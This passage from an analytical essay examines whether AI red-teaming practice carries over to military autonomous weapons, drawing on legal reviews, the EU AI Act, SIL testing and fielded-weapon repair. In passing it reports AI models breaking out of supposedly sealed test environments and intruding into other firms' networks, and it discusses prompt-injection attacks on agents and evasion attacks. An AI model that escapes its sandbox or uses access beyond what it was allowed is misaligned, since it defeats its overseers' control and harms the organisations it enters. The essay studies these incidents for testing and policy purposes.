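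The ICRC wants binding bans on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and on those designed or used to target people directly. It wants other autonomous weapons limited to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its paper gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. A drone could recognise the bus correctly every time and still attack civilians, so this restriction addresses a danger that better recognition wouldn't remove.

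Only one of the two proposed bans depends on testing. The ban on targeting people would apply whatever a weapon's test record, because it depends on the target. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people wouldn't carry a significant risk of violations, for instance against soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Deciding which weapons fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons would require evidence of how they behave, and much of that has to come from tests. A long run of successes in easy conditions wouldn't exempt a weapon.

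Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, doubts in its statement *Box IV* (2026) that testers can do this for complex systems. It told the March session that realistic simulations can only indicate how "simpler, deterministic" weapons will behave. Simulations can expose failures in complex weapons too, but the campaign is right that they can't rule out failures the simulator doesn't reproduce, and a legal review needs some assurance about those.

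Much of the disagreement is about what a state should do when the evidence about a weapon's effects is poor. Under a ban on unpredictable weapons, a state could not use a weapon until it had shown that the effects were predictable enough. Under the opposing view, the state judges for itself whether existing law allows the weapon, and outsiders may learn of a bad judgement only after an attack. Little has been published about adversarial tests of autonomous weapons in the field, so the ban seems safer for weapons that search for targets among civilians. It is harder to justify for a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea, where even Gisel considers the risks relatively limited.

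### British rules and the European exclusion

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so it must review new weapons. It also has a separate policy for military AI, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), which applies to AI throughout British defence, not only to weapons. JSP 936 implements ethical principles from 2022, one of which requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". "Demonstrably" calls for evidence and "secure" implies an attacker, but the principle doesn't specify how strong an attack a system must withstand. Directive 3000.09 explicitly mentions adaptive adversaries but doesn't specify this either.

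The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international panel initiated by the Dutch government, published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. The report mainly recommends building legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start and maintaining them throughout its life. That would help legal reviewers, because a reviewer who first learns of a flaw just before delivery may have to choose between rejecting a finished weapon and restricting its use.

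The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

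The EU AI Act therefore requires a company to have a very capable model adversarially tested before selling it to the public, but EU law requires no such test of a drone's target classifier. If an army builds a weapon on the public model, the developer's tests cover the model but not the weapon's sensors, its data links or the decision to fire. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion of military AI partly by calling public international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The parts of that framework relevant to adversarial testing are Article 36, which doesn't mention it, and an instrument that the Geneva group has until 2028 to write.

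## What the cases share, and the arguments for and against the transfer

In all eight cases an owner lets somebody look for failures, but the cases differ in most other ways:

| Case | Object tested | Assumed attacker | Access given | Measure of success | Who sees the results | What can be repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE and attack trees for machine learning | A design on paper | Outsiders, insiders and data suppliers | The full design | Relevant threats listed | The design team | The design, before anyone builds it |
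| Microsoft's red team and the DEF CON contests | Chatbots, copilots and image generators | Scammers, but also ordinary users | Mostly prompts and uploaded files | Failures that graders accept | Developers first, the public in part | Software bugs fully, model behaviour partly |
| Attacks on agents | Models that use tools | Someone who plants text for the agent to read | Repeated attempts, sometimes with a detector's scores | Share of attacks that the agent obeys | Mostly everyone | The agent's permissions, more than its obedience |
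| Frontier threat models | The most capable models | Criminals, states and the model itself | Models without their usual safeguards | Whether a model reaches a danger threshold | The company, with public summaries | Safeguards and test networks |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | An adaptive enemy of unstated skill | Unstated | "Sufficient confidence", without a number | Officials | The weapon, followed by new tests |
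| SABER | Ground vehicles and drones | A military enemy who attacks through the AI | Several levels | ARTE, which combines damage, time and cost | The government, unless DARPA approves publication | Nothing within the programme |
| STPA | A control structure | None needed | The full design | Unsafe commands found | The design team | The design's constraints |
| Legal review of weapons | A weapon and its expected use | Any enemy the state chooses to consider | The state's own test records | Whether the use would be lawful | The reviewing state | The permitted uses |

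The agent tests have the clearest measure of success, while the Directive and the legal reviews leave officials to decide what is good enough. Outsiders can read at least some of the results for commercial AI, but almost none for weapons.

### One trade or two

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming and that the two should merge. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported the stages that come before an attack in an ordinary cyber exercise, such as agreeing terms with the system's owner and scanning for weaknesses. A real attacker targets the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is AI.

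Microsoft's experience supports the proposed merger, because the attack in which a model wrote a data-copying script required knowledge of both models and ordinary software. It also suggests that the merger had begun before anyone proposed it, at least in a company that can afford both kinds of specialist.

Opponents of a merger want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties. They fear that security's rules would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that cyber red teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and networked household devices, and that even if AI differs in kind from other software, its vulnerabilities need not. Their reply is convincing for stolen data and hijacked agents, but less so for a chatbot that gives bad answers to a user in distress, a problem with no close equivalent in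 network security. Sinha and colleagues themselves advise cyber teams to consult psychologists about such cases.

They also describe a flaw that allowed outsiders to extract a model's training data. The researchers who found it told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Better coordination might have prevented that. But an AI-only reporting centre could also have passed on the warning, so the case is stronger evidence for coordination than for a merger.

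### Testing the plan

Supporters of the transfer disagree about what red teaming is. Sinha and colleagues say its defining feature is that testers imitate an adversary. Majumdar and colleagues draw on the military tradition and treat it as an exercise in critical thinking. Lawyers, managers and engineers work out together what they did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions. Majumdar and colleagues want this done at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. Before anyone writes code, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. When the system is retired, the team would check whether old backups still hold private data.

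Anthropic's three break-ins are a good argument for starting early. Someone at the planning stage could have asked what a model would do if its supposedly sealed test environment turned out to be online, a question that attacking the finished model would not have raised.

The scheme's breadth is also its weakness, because a team with questions about regulation, bias, staffing and hackers at seven stages needs a way to decide what to skip. Majumdar and colleagues report no trial in which a company used the whole scheme. They also concede that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to AI systems, because these behave probabilistically and depend so much on the people around them.

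### Forty years of software testing

Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), think people exaggerate this difference. In their November 2024 blog post, *AI Red Teaming*, they told AI evaluators to build on existing methods instead of recreating them. They place red teaming within test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which engineers have used on software for more than four decades.

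Their evidence is that ordinary software has the faults that people consider peculiar to AI. In 1986 software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors are hard to reproduce and can be hard to trace to particular lines of code. In 2021 an attacker could take full control of a machine running the web server NGINX by changing one or a few bytes of the data the server received from the network.

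Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing, to show that all software is unpredictable, but the theorem doesn't support so broad a claim. It rules out a single procedure that decides, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, and they do so for some safety-critical code. However, nobody can yet prove that a drone's classifier never mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, partly because nobody can define a bus in terms of pixels.

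The argument for the transfer is stronger on how testing is organised. Fatal errors and repeated trials are not new, so an AI company can't use novelty as an excuse for skipping the kind of test that a maker of automatic brakes has to run.

### Security theatre

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues used the phrase "security theatre", meaning measures that look protective but protect very little, about the way companies and politicians were talking about red teaming. The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 mentioned red teaming eight times without settling which risks it should catch, who should take part or what should happen to the findings. The six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared had no common standard either. Only three led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one of those led to the publication of a full set of 38,961 attacks.

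They object to red teaming as a cure for every risk, a narrower charge than the phrase suggests, and accept that companies may use it effectively in private. They also list questions for organisers, such as what level of risk is acceptable and who has to fix what the team finds. Feffer, Sinha and Heidari, who are among the best-known critics, want to repair the practice. They went on to work on the 2025 paper in favour of a merger, which answers some of these questions by listing the duties of the red team and its host.

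AI red teaming has become somewhat less theatrical since 2024. Contests to attack AI agents now report attempts and successes for named models, and hackers at DEF CON have tested a model against published claims about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their own 2026 failures in detail. But Microsoft's account of red teaming 100 products leaves out how many flaws were fixed. *Red teaming LLMs as socio-technical practice*, a 2026 study, found that people who build datasets for these tests define risk without considering the context, the type of interaction or the particular user. A company could therefore publish exact success rates for attacks that have little to do with how people use its product.

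*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, from the research institute Data & Society, raises a different objection, that the public gets to test only systems companies have already built. It draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. A visitor to DEF CON can report that a chatbot insults her community, but she has no say in whether the company builds it. The institute worked with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, where Majumdar and Pendleton also work, and proposes much the same remedy as they do, which is for testers to examine the organisation behind the model, as investigators of the Three Mile Island and Challenger accidents examined routine practice.

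This argument applies only to a narrow transfer. Public meetings before a model's training wouldn't find a jailbreak, so they can't replace testing. But they could help settle what counts as a flaw, which DEF CON's judges had to work out during the event.

### Weaker tests for defence

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the transfer does damage in defence. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and Khlaaf was formerly a safety engineer at OpenAI. They accuse AI companies of borrowing terms from safety engineering and changing their meaning. A safety case is an assurance case for one use in one setting, judged against a safety limit set in advance. They object that Google DeepMind's framework uses the safety case to set that limit.

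Khlaaf and West think the same has happened to red teaming, with testers probing a general model for harmful answers without knowing where anyone will use it. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying "vehicles" in general, and Khlaaf and West want the same for military AI. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency similarly asks the Pentagon to accredit models for specific uses and avoid blanket approval for government.

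One of the standards Khlaaf and West want to preserve is the safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. The last column below gives how many random tests the function would have to pass, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below the band's upper limit.

| Level | Permitted failures per demand | Tests needed without a failure |
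|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 |

Claude Opus 5's 0.2% failure rate for one injection attempt would fall in the SIL 2 band. But an enemy doesn't attack at random, so a weapon could reach SIL 4 in these tests and still fail whenever the enemy wanted it to. Khlaaf and West are right that red teaming can't replace the older tests, but those tests don't remove the need for red teaming.

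Established defence practice also had a large gap, since it took test teams acting as attackers to expose how insecure ordinary weapons were.

It is harder to tell whether laboratory red teaming has lowered a military standard. Khlaaf and West point to Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that assessed large general-purpose models by their capabilities instead of by traditional defence procedures. This shows that the Pentagon used a method Khlaaf and West consider weaker, but not that it dropped a test it would otherwise have run. An autonomous weapon still has to go through the Directive's realistic trials, whatever a company's red team has reported. Khlaaf and West's warning seems most important for programs that only recommend targets. These can fall outside the Directive, and an official could then more easily mistake a general safety report for a test of the actual use.

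### When nobody is attacking

Threat models usually start from an opponent, but several of the failures in these cases, such as the idle navy boats, involved no opponent. STPA covers both these failures and deliberate attacks, so an analyst who starts with STPA loses little except the ranking of attacks by cost.

In the July 2026 incident, the intruder was the system being tested. A year earlier, Sinha and colleagues had suggested that security teams could treat a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, much like a disloyal employee. They also thought that such models posed very little risk at the time. Their comparison has held up better than their risk estimate. Firms already limit what each employee can access and keep records of what staff do, and stricter limits would have helped at OpenAI. The comparison is weaker on scale, because a disloyal employee can't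 normally find 700 colleagues willing to join in within days.

CNAS (2026) finds a similar overlap between misalignment and sabotage by an adversary. Many of the same tools detect and limit both, but misalignment can arise in training without an adversary and may get worse as systems become more capable. The lack of an adversary is therefore a reason to widen the threat model rather than abandon it.

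### Flaws without a specification

A default password that lets a stranger control a weapon is a flaw regardless of what is in the manual, but with most model behaviour, a tester can show a flaw only after somebody has stated what the system should do. The hackers who tested OLMo had a model card to compare its behaviour against. For the agents, the standard was the user's request, which made a planted instruction easy to recognise.

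Whoever writes the specification also decides what counts as a flaw. DEF CON's organisers had little to lose by exaggerating the claims in OLMo's model card, but a company selling a product has an incentive to promise less, because fewer flaws can then be proved. Data & Society's question of who gets to define problematic behaviour therefore matters in practice to testers.

The Directive defines unintended engagements but sets no acceptable rate for them, so the advantage of weapons over AI here is smaller than it first appears. A red team that makes a drone hit the wrong vehicle once in 500 attempts has found a failure, but officials still have to decide whether to reject the drone because of it.

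### Faults that no patch removes

Microsoft's engineers fixed a video service largely by updating one program. No similar fix exists for evasion attacks, and Sinha and colleagues write that researchers have made little progress against them in more than a decade.

Security engineers also have to work around some permanent faults. Spectre is a class of weaknesses in modern processors that nobody expects to eliminate completely. The Border Gateway Protocol, which is used to route internet traffic between networks, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. In both cases, engineers block the known attacks where they can, make others harder to carry out and add defences around the weak part. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI. They would also record the weakness as a class and each attack as a separate vulnerability, so that a company could report that it had blocked one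 misleading sticker without implying that it had blocked all of them.

Limits on an agent's tools follow this approach, and they have worked better than most attempts to make the model itself obey. The approach helps less with a drone that has to recognise a launcher by itself. An e-mail agent's actions can go through a permission check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but the drone's judgement is the main safeguard against hitting a bus. Its designers can add a second sensor with different weaknesses or require an operator's approval, though requiring approval makes the weapon less autonomous.

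### When the red team finds nothing

A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but an attack may fail only because the attacker lacks skill. Suppose a new system has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, and a red team that would find such a flaw 70% of the time finds nothing. The chance that the flaw exists falls to (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5), or about 23%. If the team would find it 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%.

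A report that finds no flaws therefore needs some evidence of how good the team is. Most of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had near-perfect results until better attackers tried them. One way to estimate a team's skill is to plant known flaws and count how many the team finds. If it finds 14 out of 20, a reasonable first guess is that it also finds 70% of the real flaws, provided that the two kinds are about equally hard to find. The planted flaws may well be easier to find, because they are limited to what somebody has already thought of.

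Network security has the same problem, so this is a limit of red teaming in general and not an argument against applying it to AI. The limit is still an argument against using a red team's report to certify that a system is safe.

### Who does the testing

Spring and Bawa define AI red teaming as evaluation by a third party, which would exclude Microsoft's team and most of the testing that AI companies do. That definition is too strict, because employees can test a product before release, with access that a company might refuse to outsiders. Employees report to the people who want to sell the product, but outsiders can have ties to the company too. The investigators who examined OpenAI's breach came from other organisations, yet they depended on OpenAI for access and accepted credits to use its models.

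Khlaaf has called it a conflict of interest to trust companies to report the risks of their own products, according to the AI Now Institute's *Related Press*. The same issue now arises in Pentagon contracts quoted in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, under which AI companies are to help the Department understand the risks of coming models. The stated reason is that these companies have a clear view of what is coming next. Khlaaf doubts that companies whose models broke into other firms' networks are fit to help build the guardrails. The companies' knowledge is still worth having, as long as someone else decides whether a model is safe enough to use.

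Khlaaf and West would go further and not let testers set the limit on acceptable risk. They follow Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who held that technologists in a democracy should measure risk and leave elected bodies and regulators to decide how much of it to accept.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Pentagon to move beyond vendor-led evaluations and to red team models before deployment. That work requires staff, and in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf objects that the Pentagon had recently cut its independent testing office by half.

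### When the object is a weapon

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can see both failed and successful attacks on it, and can close accounts or limit retries. An enemy state can practise on a captured drone in its own laboratory, unseen by the army that lost the drone, and save its best attack for when it matters most. In this respect a weapon resembles an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Sinha and colleagues note that developers of open models have to defend against attackers with white-box access and can't fix a vulnerability after release.

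Errors also do more harm in weapons. OLMo's invented law about food trucks hurt nobody, so its developers could publish it and learn from it. Software companies often release a product to a few customers first to see what goes wrong, but it would be unacceptable to find out this way whether a drone attacks buses. Caution is not always safe for a weapon either. A chatbot can refuse a request when it is unsure, but if a gun does not fire at an incoming missile, its crew may be killed.

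Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as the limit for such errors, because AI fails differently from people and less predictably. That is a good reason not to rely on a single average, but a commander choosing between a drone and an artillery barrage still needs to compare them. Testers can help by reporting what each is likely to hit and under which conditions.

Flaws take longer to repair in fielded weapons than in online services. Suppose an enemy finds a decoy that fools the classifier on 1,000 drones. Retraining takes five days and new tests take 20, after which technicians can update 50 drones a day, finishing on day 45. A company with the same problem in an online service could replace the model for every customer on day 25, and could probably switch off the dangerous feature within hours. The army could also forbid attacks near roads in the meantime, but its drones would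 then be much less useful. Skipping the tests would save 20 days but might introduce a worse fault.

Some military AI will change even when no one has found a flaw. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that generative models change constantly, which makes "test now, deploy forever" obsolete. If each version took 20 days to test, a weapon that received a new model every month would keep its testers busy two days out of three.

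Secrecy makes it harder to share test findings. Khlaaf and West point out that company secrecy about a model and military classification of its use make each other worse. The developer may not know how the army uses the model, and the army may not know how the developer trained it. If two armed services buy the same classifier and one discovers a decoy that fools it, the other needs to know. In commercial AI, the training-data flaw reached a second company's models even though researchers were free to talk about it.

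Publishing flaws is unsuitable for most weapons. In cybersecurity, a researcher usually reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the owner has had time to repair it. Repairing a weapon might take months, and the enemy could learn from the publication how to defeat every drone that hadn't yet been repaired. Independent researchers also can't lawfully obtain an armed drone to test. Armed forces could run a closed version of the same system, in which programme offices and allies have a duty to warn one another. Civilians near the target, who are most at risk from a mistake, would still have no part in it.

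Accidents in use are the remaining source of evidence, and the military may find them hard to learn from. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, reconstructed their breaches from transcripts. Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports testimony from Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, that it can be difficult to establish afterwards how a complex statistical system reached a recommendation. In May the Pentagon's inspector general found that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm, and that the senior committee responsible had stopped meeting. Without such records, the Pentagon will struggle to find out which errors its tests missed.
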